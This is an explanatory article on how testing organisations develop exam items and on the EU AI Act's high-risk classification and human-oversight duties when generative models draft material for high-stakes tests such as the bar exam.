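# Human oversight duties when generative AI drafts material for high-stakes tests

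## How a test item is made and where a generative model enters

Testing organisations use generative AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft exam questions and reading passages. Human oversight means that qualified people check these drafts, and can change or reject them, before they count towards anyone's result. Some of these exams decide who enters a university or who may practise a profession. One of them, the California bar exam of February 2025, contained AI-drafted questions and is documented in detail in public records. Testing organisations reviewed human-written questions long before language models existed, and their oversight of AI drafts is largely an adaptation of that process.

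### What a high-stakes test has to get right

The glossary of NCME, the American professional body for specialists in educational measurement, defines a test as high-stakes when its results have important and direct consequences for the people, programmes or institutions involved. The stakes depend on how the results are used, so a reading passage that is harmless in a practice booklet may help end a career when it appears in a licensing exam.

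The other qualities of a test depend on its validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations and quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), define validity, in substance, as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) concludes from this that a test is never valid in the abstract. Evidence and theory must support the inference drawn from the score, for example that a candidate who passed knows enough law to advise clients. Such an inference can fail because the test leaves out something important or measures something irrelevant, such as skill at decoding muddled sentences.

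A test is reliable if a candidate who sat it twice, or sat two equivalent versions, would get nearly the same score. No test is perfectly reliable, so every score has a margin of error. That margin matters most near the pass mark, where a single bad question can decide whether a candidate passes.

Fairness has several meanings in the literature. For the National Research Council, the core meaning is that scores should be comparably valid across people and groups. A test is unfair if it systematically underestimates what members of one group know. A difference in average scores between two groups does not by itself prove a test unfair, since the groups may differ in what they have had the chance to learn.

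### The life of one item

An item is one scored test question, with its correct answer and any wrong options. *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015) includes a sample item from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the 200-question test that 54 American jurisdictions use when they admit lawyers. In the stem, or factual scenario, a woman sues a retailer in a court of State B, where the retailer has its main place of business. Twenty days after receiving the papers, the retailer files to move the case to federal court. The examinee must decide whether the move was proper. The key, or correct answer, is no, because the retailer is a citizen of State B. One of the three distractors, or wrong options, is also "no", but on the ground that the retailer acted too late. That option is wrong only because federal law allows thirty days. If Congress cut the period to fifteen days, the item would have two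 correct answers without any change to its wording.

An item of this kind starts from a content outline, or blueprint. At NBME, which makes medical examinations in the United States, measurement specialists and subject experts work together to define what the exam will measure and what may be inferred about the learner from a score (NBME, 2026). The plan is still very easy to change at this stage.

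The next step is drafting the item. In *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams* (The Bar Examiner, 2019), the law professor Timothy Davis, then chair of the contracts committee, describes the process for the MBE, which can take up to three years from draft to exam. A committee member receives a topic, such as the formation of contracts, and writes the item alone, drawing on cases, treatises and professional experience. The member must also cite the rule or case that supports the key. Staff then enter the draft into a database, which according to Hill tracks the edits and later the item's performance.

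The item then goes through editing and content review. A test editor, who is also a lawyer, checks that the key is correct, that no distractor is a second correct answer and that the cited authority supports the key. Two outside experts, one in practice and one in a law school, judge whether the item reflects current law, is realistic and is free of subtle bias. These reviewers advise the drafting committee, which meets twice a year and decides whether to approve the item for a field test, send it back to a member for rewriting, or retire it before any candidate has seen it. Up to this point, the organisation can undo everything and lose only the reviewers' time.

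In the field test, real candidates answer the item, but it does not count toward their scores. The Bar Examiner reported in 2019 that 25 of the 200 questions on the MBE were unscored trial items, which candidates could not tell from the rest. Statistical staff then check that the item is neither too easy nor too hard, and that candidates who answered it correctly also tended to score well on the whole exam. Items that fail these checks go back to the committee for rewriting or retirement. Under the standards of ETS, a large American testing organisation, a substantially revised item should go through a new field test where feasible. When a field test is not practicable, ETS asks instead for small pilot tests, information about similar items, or a statistical check after the exam but before scores are released.

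Editors and committee chairs then choose items for an exam, and the committee reviews the proposed set at two more meetings to confirm that the law is current and the keyed answers are correct. Items cannot be reworded once they are printed. In Hill's schedule for 2015, items were prepared for printing about nine months before a February exam and about twenty months before a July one, which left plenty of time for the law to change after an item was finished.

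One safeguard remains at scoring, when staff review how every scored item performed before they calculate final scores. If an item was extremely difficult or drew complaints from candidates, committee members discuss it by teleconference and confirm the key. The organisation can still correct a wrong key or leave the item out of the score, but it cannot restore the time candidates spent on a question with no right answer. After results are released, a correction means rescoring people who already know whether they passed.

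The cycle ends when an item is retired. In an account published by AccessLex, a legal education organisation, bar examiners say they use an item in only a few sittings and then never again. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes how the committees periodically review an item to keep its content up to date until it is retired. Retiring a faulty item protects only later candidates.

Many items are rejected during this process. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, studied 52,759 English and mathematics items written for American state school tests. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34% of them. Items rejected before field testing made up 14% of the whole set, so roughly another 20% were rejected later, after students had answered them. These figures do not show how many faults content reviewers missed, because some rejections had nothing to do with content,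 and Maeda and Lu found no usable reason on file for about four-fifths of the rejected items they checked.

### Difficulty, discrimination and differential item functioning

Three statistics carry most of the weight after a field test. Difficulty is the proportion of test takers who answer the item correctly, so that, confusingly, a higher figure means an easier item. Discrimination is how well the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. The usual measure is the correlation between success on the item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the total score. It runs from −1 to 1, and a good item has a clearly positive value. Suppose six people take a 100-point test that includes two items:

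| Total score | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | right | wrong |
| 80 | right | right |
| 70 | wrong | wrong |
| 50 | right | wrong |
| 40 | wrong | right |
| 30 | wrong | right |

Both items have a difficulty of 0.5, since three of the six people got each one right. Their discrimination is very different. For item A the correlation with the total score is about 0.62, and for item B it is about −0.46, because weaker candidates did better on it than stronger ones. (Six people are far too few for a real analysis.)

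A negative value often means that the item is miskeyed, so the answer scored as correct is wrong. Candidates who know the subject pick the right option and lose the mark. If item A had been miskeyed and the other three people had chosen the option scored as correct, its correlation would have been about −0.6. But this check can miss an outdated key. If the key reflects a rule that changed last year and most well-prepared candidates learned the old rule, they will choose the outdated answer and the item will look excellent. Only a reader who knows the current rule can find that fault. Maeda and Lu point out that response data also reveal some weaknesses that human readers miss.

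Differential item functioning means that equally able members of two groups perform differently on an item. According to ETS, analysts generally treat people as equally able when they have the same total score. If, among candidates who all scored 70, 80% of one group and 55% of another answer an item correctly, something other than general ability is affecting their answers. The cause may be harmless, or the item may be unfair, as when a question on contract damages makes sense only to people who follow baseball. The statistic flags the item, but experts have to work out why the groups differ and whether the reason is something the test should measure. A small field test may not include enough people in each group for the analysis.

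### What a language model does in this process

A language model enters mainly at the drafting stage. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment from its instructions and what it has written so far. Given suitable instructions, it will write a stimulus (the passage or case on which items are based), a stem, a key with an explanation, and a set of distractors. The instructions may only describe the task, or may also include an existing text as an example.

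In *From Promise to Practice*, Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner (2026) report on their experiment with German reading passages for fifth-grade pupils in Luxembourg, which they generated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Most reviewers could not consistently tell the machine's texts from human ones. Giving the model an example worked particularly well for informative texts, while human authors kept an advantage in stories. The experiment examined how people perceived the quality of the passages, and the two researchers insist that only trials in real tests can show whether such passages measure reading well. The result is still awkward for reviewers, because polished prose no longer indicates that a competent person wrote the text.

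Models can also vary existing items. This follows an older technique called automatic item generation, in which specialists build a template and a program fills in the blanks. The technique separates "radicals", the features that make a question harder or easier, from "incidentals", such as names and places, which can change without affecting difficulty. Burke (2025), in *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation*, applied the same division to a chatbot in two undergraduate business courses in Switzerland. The instructor fixed the radicals in advance, asked for parallel versions, and read each draft. In the model's drafts, the instructor caught cut-off values that left students with no data to analyse, and vague time spans where the task needed exact dates. In this small classroom trial, one person set the task, reviewed the output and kept the record, whereas a licensing exam would divide those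 jobs among many people.

In the bar examiners' process, the drafter starts from a legal source and is the first subject expert to think the item through. When a model writes the draft, the reviewer may be the first expert to consider whether the key is correct, and the model may have invented the citation attached to it. A model also speeds up drafting without speeding up expert review, so each reviewer's backlog can grow.

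### Overseeing a draft and overseeing a decision

Other uses of AI in testing raise different problems. In automated scoring, a computer marks an essay or other written answer. Proctoring software monitors candidates during the exam and may flag someone for suspected cheating. Both produce a result about an identifiable person, which an overseer can check against the essay and marking rules or the recording of the session. That person usually knows the result exists and may be able to contest it.

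The overseer of a drafting model judges each item before anyone has taken the test. Until the field test there are no data, so the reviewer has only the item and their own knowledge of the subject. Rejecting a bad draft at this stage harms nobody, but missing one can affect many candidates. If 4,000 candidates receive a miskeyed item and 60% of them choose the answer that is really right, 2,400 people lose a mark they earned, while those who chose the wrongly credited option gain one. A defective scoring model can also misjudge thousands of people, but it leaves separate results that someone can sample and re-mark. A faulty item applies the same error to everyone who gets it, and because exam questions are confidential, few candidates can prove the error.

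The main legal text on such oversight is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority in professional activity. A testing organisation that drafts items with a commercial chatbot is therefore a deployer, and one that commissions its own drafting tool and runs it under its own name may be a provider too. The Act's strictest duties short of prohibition, including human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. Education is one of the areas the Act lists, but whether that covers a system that only drafts test material is disputed. For the listed areas,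 these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that date is fixed and does not depend on the publication of technical standards.

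## When drafting test material brings legal oversight duties

A testing organisation that drafts items with a language model has a duty of human oversight under the EU AI Act only if its system counts as high-risk. The Act has no specific rule on writing exams. The classification depends on a list of uses in Annex III and on an exemption in Article 6(3), known as the filter. Neither provision applies yet, so no court has settled their scope.

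### The education uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, and names particular uses within each. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the EU's legal database, has four uses under point 3, on education and vocational training:

- 3(a): determining access or admission to educational and vocational institutions, or assigning people to them
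- 3(b): evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer a person's learning
- 3(c): assessing the level of education that someone will receive or will be able to enter
- 3(d): monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Only uses on the list count, and the European Commission must adopt a formal legal act to add one. Point 3(d) covers proctoring, so it does not apply to drafting. The other three points depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

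The fullest guide to these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. Under the guidelines, point 3(b) covers summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, but not formative evaluation, which gives students feedback while they learn. Classification depends on how the results are used, so a learning assistant that reports on a student's progress is high-risk if the teacher also relies on its reports for end-of-term grades.

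### The Article 6(3) filter

A system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, it must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives an education example for each.

| Ground | Example from education |
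|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | A calculator works out a student's average grade from marks and their weights |
| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | A checker finds errors and ambiguous wording in an exam that a teacher has prepared |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | A tool flags grades that depart from an instructor's usual pattern, and a person investigates |
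| (d) It performs a task preparatory to an assessment | A tool generates questions that an educator can use to assess whether a student is ready for a course |

The European Commission wants each ground interpreted narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider needs to meet only one ground and does not have to pass a further risk test. But the provider must read that ground in light of the general condition, so a task that shapes the outcome of a decision does not count as preparatory merely because it comes early.

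The filter does not apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance or reliability. A tool that drafts the same items for everyone normally holds no data about test takers, so it does not profile them. A tool that analyses one student's past errors and writes questions to target them comes much closer to profiling. The readiness tool in the table also comes close, since it uses data about the student's earlier education and work experience. The Commission still exempts it, presumably because it suggests questions and leaves the judgement of the student to the educator.

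A provider that relies on the filter has to put its reasons in writing before the system goes on the market or into service. Under the draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, state which ground applies and why, and explain why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. An authority that finds a misclassification can order corrections, and it can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules.

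Providers must write this assessment only for systems that fall under Annex III. A provider that believes its drafting tool is outside the list doesn't have to register the tool or produce an assessment. For a test maker, a tool outside the list therefore differs from one that is listed but exempt, even though neither brings the high-risk duties.

### Two readings of the same words

In a March 2026 white paper for test developers, Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner describe AI systems used in education, for instance to assess learning outcomes, as "categorically" high-risk. They say that using generative AI for item content automatically triggers the high-risk duties, but elsewhere they argue that preparatory drafting might be exempt. These positions are compatible only if high-risk status is a default that a provider can rebut through the filter, which would make the status far from automatic.

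The broad view goes too far when applied to education in general. Annex III is a closed list, and the European Commission places several educational tools outside it, including a pronunciation trainer whose feedback never counts towards a grade. The argument is stronger for exams. A drafting system may write the answer key that a grading system applies. An error in the key can lose a candidate the same mark as an error in applying it, so it would be odd for the law to require close oversight of grading systems and ignore drafting systems.

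The narrow view rests on the wording of point 3(b), which covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Recital 56* page, which gives the lawmakers' explanation of the education uses, refers to evaluating the learning outcomes "of persons", and a drafting tool does not evaluate anyone. Paragraph 223 of the draft guidelines supports this reading by limiting 3(b) to systems that "make an evaluation towards a final decision" on the basis of a summative assessment. The standard example on the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page is exam scoring. On this view, a drafting tool falls outside Annex III, so the filter is not needed.

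The exam quality checker is a problem for the narrow view. It checks a teacher's exam for grammar, ambiguity and inconsistencies with the marking rubric, and suggests revisions. It doesn't process students' answers or evaluate anyone. Read literally, paragraph 223 would put the checker outside point 3(b). Yet the European Commission lists it among the systems that fall within that point and are exempt only because of the filter. A tool that writes exam questions affects the evaluation more than one that corrects their grammar, so if point 3(b) covers the checker, it should also cover the tool that writes the questions. Either paragraph 223 is too loosely worded or the Commission has listed the checker under the wrong heading.

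If a system that generates exam questions falls within a listed high-risk use, it needs one of the four grounds to be exempt, and the reasons that exempt the checking system do not apply to it. Ground (b) requires the system to refine the result of a human activity that is already complete. The Commission stresses that the checking system does not change the exam's core content, its difficulty or the educational intent behind the questions. A generator produces the core content and largely sets the difficulty. It also writes first and a human then improves the result, which reverses the order that ground (b) requires.

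Ground (d) is more plausible, because the readiness tool also generates questions. Drafting takes place before anyone sits the exam, and it treats all candidates alike. In a comparable public benefits example, the European Commission accepts a system as preparatory when it gives an official general legal references and does not analyse the case at hand. A test maker could argue that an item bank is similarly general material.

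The comparison is weaker than it looks. An educator who receives suggested questions about a student's readiness can choose which to ask, follow up on the answers, and then form a view. In a multiple-choice exam, answers are scored against the key without anyone forming a view of the candidate. The guidelines also consider how close a task is to the final decision, and they adopt the condition in the Act's recitals that a preparatory output must have very little possible impact on the assessment that follows. A miskeyed item can change the result of a candidate near the pass mark. The readiness example also falls under point 3(c), on placement, and the Commission does not say that the same reasoning holds for a graded exam under 3(b).

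None of the Commission's education examples is a system that writes a graded exam. The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive, so this omission isn't evidence that such systems are exempt. During the consultation, the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for people who work with digital assessment, suggested in its *EU AI Act* article that content drafting "may raise different questions" from AI that makes or supports decisions about candidates. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the association asked for regulation that recognises such differences. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the distinction is fair.

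Based on the Act's wording alone, the narrow view is probably the better reading for a tool that only drafts, but it is a poor basis for planning because the Commission's treatment of the exam checker contradicts it. An organisation is most exposed if its model writes complete scored items, with their keys, for a summative exam. It cannot use ground (b), and its case under ground (d) is open to challenge, so it would be prudent to prepare for high-risk duties unless the final guidelines rule them out.

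### Why human review does not settle the matter

Expert approval of every item before use, which test makers often point out, is mostly irrelevant to whether a system is classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission, only a system's intended purpose decides whether it falls under Annex III, and having a human in the process does not change that purpose. Human oversight is one of the requirements that a high-risk system has to meet. If oversight also removed high-risk status, every system that complied with the requirement would no longer be subject to it.

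Review has a limited role under the filter. How people work with a system can help to show that its task is narrow, preparatory or confined to improving finished human work. Suppose two organisations have identical approval committees. In the first, a model suggests ten topics and a subject expert writes the items. In the second, the model produces finished items and the expert reads them. The first organisation has a good claim that its system does preparatory work, because the model produces only topics. The committee does not strengthen the second organisation's claim, because a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by writing a review requirement into its instructions.

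An AI system can also lose its exemption when it is combined with others. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems as a single system when they work as parts of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A product that drafts items, gives them to a student and scores the answers is therefore high-risk as a whole, even if the drafting module alone could have qualified for the filter. A module remains eligible only if it is genuinely separable and does not supply outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. An item bank kept apart from the scoring software has a better claim to be separable than a program that writes a new question in response to each answer.

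### Five hard cases

Suppose a university asks a model for a reading passage for its entrance test, and lecturers then write the items and the key. The relevant use is admission, under point 3(a). The Commission's examples of that use are systems that evaluate applications, transcripts and test scores, or assign people to places, and a passage generator does none of this. Even if generating the passage counted as part of determining admission, ground (d) would fit it better than it fits finished items, because people still have to create everything that earns a mark. The passage can still be unfair to some candidates, but the case for treating the model as low-risk is strong. That case weakens considerably if the model also writes the questions.

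A teacher's final exam is a harder legal case, though it looks more modest. The grade is summative, so point 3(b) may apply. If a chatbot only tidies the wording of an exam the teacher wrote, the situation matches the exempt checker. If the chatbot writes the exam and the teacher tidies the wording, ground (b) no longer applies, and the school must rely on ground (d) or on the narrow reading of 3(b). The broad reading is uncomfortable here, because a school could take on high-risk duties when one teacher asks a chatbot for twenty questions on photosynthesis. Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner complain that some of the Act's classifications appear arbitrary and potentially disproportionate. That is a reason to expect a court to look for a narrower reading, though it does not supply one.

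The white paper's reference case is Luxembourg's national school monitoring test, the Épreuves standardisées, which it describes as low-stakes for students. Under the draft guidelines, such a test may fall outside point 3(b). If the results describe schools or the country and no decision about a pupil depends on them, even the scoring software does not evaluate anyone for a final decision. The Commission also excludes systems that analyse trends in educational attainment, because nobody uses their output to place individual students. The answer changes if teachers receive individual results and use them for grades or placement. Point 3(b) does not mention stakes and expressly includes outcomes used to steer learning, so excluding low-stakes tests depends on the Commission's interpretation. A government's powers over schools do not affect the classification.

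A professional licensing exam run outside any school may have the highest stakes of the five and still fall outside point 3. The European Commission limits all of point 3 to systems for use within, or in the context of, educational and vocational training institutions. It defines these institutions broadly, including adult and non-formal education, but a bar authority that sets an exam and teaches nobody is hard to describe as one. An exam that completes an apprenticeship is different because it is part of vocational training.

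Two arguments support including licensing exams under point 3(b). First, the words about institutions stand next to the clause on steering the learning process, so the earlier part, on evaluating learning outcomes, can be read without them. Second, in discussing software that people use to learn on their own, the Commission treats a system as high-risk if it leads to a credential that public authorities recognise, because of the effect on the person's career. That reason applies at least as strongly to a licence. Point 4 of Annex III offers little help. Its heading mentions access to self-employment, which a lawyer's or doctor's licence gives, but the uses listed under it concern recruitment, selection and existing work relationships. The legal case for requiring oversight can therefore be weaker for an exam that decides whether someone may practise a profession than for a school leaving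 exam.

A hiring test falls under point 4(a), which covers systems for the recruitment or selection of people, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Software that scores the test is plainly included. An employer would find it harder than an education provider to argue that a tool that writes the test is outside the list. Point 3(b) names an act of evaluation, while point 4(a) names the whole process of recruitment, including job advertising, which happens before any candidate is evaluated. The employer would therefore depend more on the preparatory ground of the filter.

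### When a test maker becomes a provider

The heavier duties fall on providers, so it matters who the provider is. A testing organisation that uses someone else's chatbot usually starts as a deployer. Article 25 of the Act describes how it can become a provider of a high-risk system, and the European Commission summarises three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
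- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third matters most for general chatbots. Suppose a vendor sells a chatbot for office work and consistently excludes its use in examinations. A test maker that configures it to grade candidates' essays gives it a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's obligations for that system. If the test maker uses the chatbot only to draft items, the result depends on the dispute over point 3(b) and the filter, because Article 25 shifts the provider role only when the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

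If a vendor's terms, advertising and documentation present its chatbot as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the test maker would remain a deployer. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not protect a vendor whose examples promote that use, so a test maker has to read the vendor's marketing as well as the contract.

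The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the rules that apply after such a change of roles. The original vendor ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the same exclusion that makes the test maker a provider can also free the vendor from helping it. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the underlying model, to settle information and technical access in a written agreement. A test maker should obtain that agreement before it builds anything, while it can still choose another supplier.

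Organisations that rely on the filter also face a gap in the documentation duty. The provider must document a "not high-risk" finding, but a chatbot vendor that did not intend its product for exams will not write an assessment of item drafting. On a literal reading, the change-of-purpose rule makes the test maker a provider only if the system becomes high-risk, and a test maker relying on the filter denies that it does. There may therefore be nobody who has to write the document, though the Commission may address this in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25. A test maker that wants to defend its position later would do well to write the assessment anyway. One that buys a specialised drafting tool can check the EU database to see whether the provider has claimed an exemption, as the Commission encourages deployers to do.

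### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 in both education and hiring. The classification rules apply from the same date, so the duty to document reliance on the filter also starts then. Every organisation that uses AI professionally already has a general duty to support the AI literacy of its staff.

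Some systems will have longer to comply. If a provider has placed a high-risk system on the market or put it into service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A drafting tool that a private testing company installs in early 2027 and leaves unchanged could stay outside the duties indefinitely. Vendors often replace their language models, so it will matter a great deal whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant design change. The regulation does not specifically address this. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the Omnibus has replaced that date.

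The Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The draft came out in May, more than three months late, and the consultation on it ran until 23 July. In September 2026 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still listed the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026. A test maker that used the May draft to classify its drafting system should check the education examples in the final version, starting with whether the exam checker still falls under point 3(b).

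## What the law and professional standards require of the overseer

If a drafting system is high-risk, two articles of the EU AI Act govern its oversight. Article 14 sets out what the provider must build, and Article 26 sets out how the deployer must staff and run the review. Neither mentions test items, so test makers have to work out how both articles apply to items, and some of the wording fits poorly.

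### How the duty divides

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight needed depends on those risks, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a lock that keeps a draft out of the item bank until a named expert approves it. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as checking every legal citation against its source.

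The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Under paragraph 1, the deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. Paragraph 2 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Under paragraph 5, it must monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

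Serious incidents must also be reported immediately. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A set of items that put disabled candidates at an unlawful disadvantage could qualify, but one miskeyed item probably would not.

Paragraph 3 lets the deployer organise its own resources as it chooses when it carries out the provider's measures. It can use staff or freelancers, a committee or a single reader. The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match. A testing organisation that has two experts read each item is following professional practice or its own rules.

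### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty also falls on the provider, so a reviewer who misses a wrong answer key does not breach Article 14.

The article's earlier requirement that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use" is the hardest to apply to drafting tools. It suits proctoring software, which someone can watch as it runs, but a drafting tool may run for a minute and produce an item that candidates first see three years later. It is safer for a test maker to treat expert review as part of the tool's use. The article's purpose supports this reading, because the risk to candidates comes from what the organisation later does with the draft. A literal reading would limit the duty to the drafting session, when nobody is at risk, and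 exclude content review.

**(a) Understanding the system's limits and monitoring it.** A reviewer needs to know where the model tends to fail, for instance whether its knowledge of the law stops at a certain date. Article 14 also refers to detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which is difficult from a single draft. Someone who reads twelve items from a batch of six hundred may notice one wrong key, but will not notice that option C is the key in half the batch or that forty items use nearly the same scenario. The organisation therefore also needs an overseer who looks at whole batches and compares rejection rates between topics and model versions.

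**(b) Staying aware of automation bias.** Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act particularly mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. A system that drafts test items fits that description better than it first appears, because each answer key it drafts is in effect a recommendation about which answer to score as correct.

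But the provision only requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, so a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find this requirement difficult to enforce. They also criticise its focus on providers, because the bias comes from both a system's design and the context in which people use it. In a testing organisation, the deployer controls much of that context, including how many drafts a reviewer gets and how soon they are due. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a reviewer took a course on automation bias, but has no simple way to test whether the reviewer was still alert at the hundredth item.

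**(c) Interpreting the output correctly.** The wording suits a system that produces a number an overseer might misread, such as a 70% probability of cheating. A draft item is ordinary prose, but a reviewer can misread the material that comes with it, especially the model's explanation of the key. That explanation is also generated text and can sound convincing when the key is wrong, so the reviewer should look up any citations in it.

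One technique that does carry over is the counterfactual, which shows what would have to be different for the output to change. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends it. For a test item, the reviewer can ask what change in the facts or the law would make a distractor correct. In the bar exam item about moving a case to federal court, a shorter deadline would make a distractor correct. A reviewer who can't answer the question has not yet established why the distractor is wrong.

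**(d) Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output.** This provision fits item review well. Before the exam, an expert can reject a draft, correct its key or go back to an earlier version. After the exam, reversing the output means rescoring. The provision also covers the decision not to use the system in a particular situation. A content reviewer usually cannot make that decision, because the draft already exists. It belongs to whoever commissions the items, who could decide, for example, that the model will not write about a statute that changed last month.

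**(e) Stopping the system.** Article 14 refers to a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping a drafting tool prevents new drafts but leaves the old ones in the item bank. If reviewers discover the day before an exam that a model has been inventing court cases, switching it off won't remove the affected items from that exam. A more useful equivalent is to hold every item from that model version, including those already in an assembled exam, until an expert has checked them again. A safe state then means that the exam can go ahead without those items, which requires reserve items. AESIA similarly recommends combining a means of immediate deactivation with a continuity plan that allows the underlying process to recover.

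### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) names these four attributes without defining them, so a testing organisation has to decide what each one means in its own process.

A reviewer's competence depends on the item. A lawyer who has practised only family law may judge a question on secured lending poorly. An editor may notice that a stem has two meanings but miss a rule that changed last year, while a subject expert may do the reverse. Few people have both skills, so most organisations will need at least two kinds of reviewer, although the Act does not set a number. A workable criterion for the subject expert is recent practice or teaching in the item's topic, rather than a general qualification in the field.

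Training has to cover the particular system. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the coming standard will call for providers to include competency requirements in their instructions for use. AESIA recommends that training end with an evaluation of what people have learned, and its worked example emphasizes new versions of the system. An item reviewer who has learned to look for one model's typical faults may overlook those of its successor.

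Whether an overseer has enough authority is easiest to judge shortly before an exam. If a reviewer finds the evening before that an item has two correct answers, but only a committee that next meets in a month can withdraw it, the reviewer has no real oversight. A sensible arrangement is to name a duty officer in advance who can withdraw an item alone, and to require a second person's agreement before anyone puts it back. In a computer-based exam, the officer can replace the item with a reserve. If the booklets are already printed, the officer can only leave the item unscored. Withdrawing one item out of 200 changes little, but withdrawing thirty may leave the exam unable to cover its blueprint, so someone with the authority to postpone the exam must also be reachable.

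Support includes enough time to check each draft. A reviewer with 200 drafts and one eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, with no breaks, which is rarely enough to look up a citation and read the source. Reviewers also need access to the legal database or clinical guideline that would settle a doubt, a measurement specialist to consult about question difficulty, and managers who do not treat a high rejection rate as poor productivity.

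### A chatbot with no instructions for testing

Article 26(1) depends on there being instructions for use, which the Act defines as information from the provider for the deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. A testing organisation's own staff manual does not count unless the organisation is also the provider. General chatbots may come with no guidance on exams beyond a warning to check the output, which does not help a reviewer decide what to check in a test item.

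If the test maker has become the provider of a high-risk system, it must design the oversight measures itself. If the vendor is the provider, the vendor must supply the missing instructions, and the test maker should ask for them in writing. Until they arrive, the test maker has no specific instructions to follow and will struggle to show that it complies with Article 26(1).

The organisation could instead buy a specialised drafting tool whose provider has written instructions for exams, or limit the chatbot to suggesting topics, which makes high-risk status less likely. It could also write full instructions itself and accept that this is a provider's job. To do so, it would run the model on each subject in the blueprint and have experts record the faults in a sample of its drafts. It could then use the results to decide which kinds of item the model may write, what reviewers must check each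 time, and how many faults should lead to a halt. This testing is worth doing even if the system turns out not to be high-risk, because otherwise the organisation will learn about the model's weaknesses during live review.

### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. The *AI literacy* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the version that the Digital Omnibus introduced in July 2026. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who deal with AI systems on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, the context of use and the people the system will be used on. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, so an organisation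 must make a real effort but is not responsible for the result.

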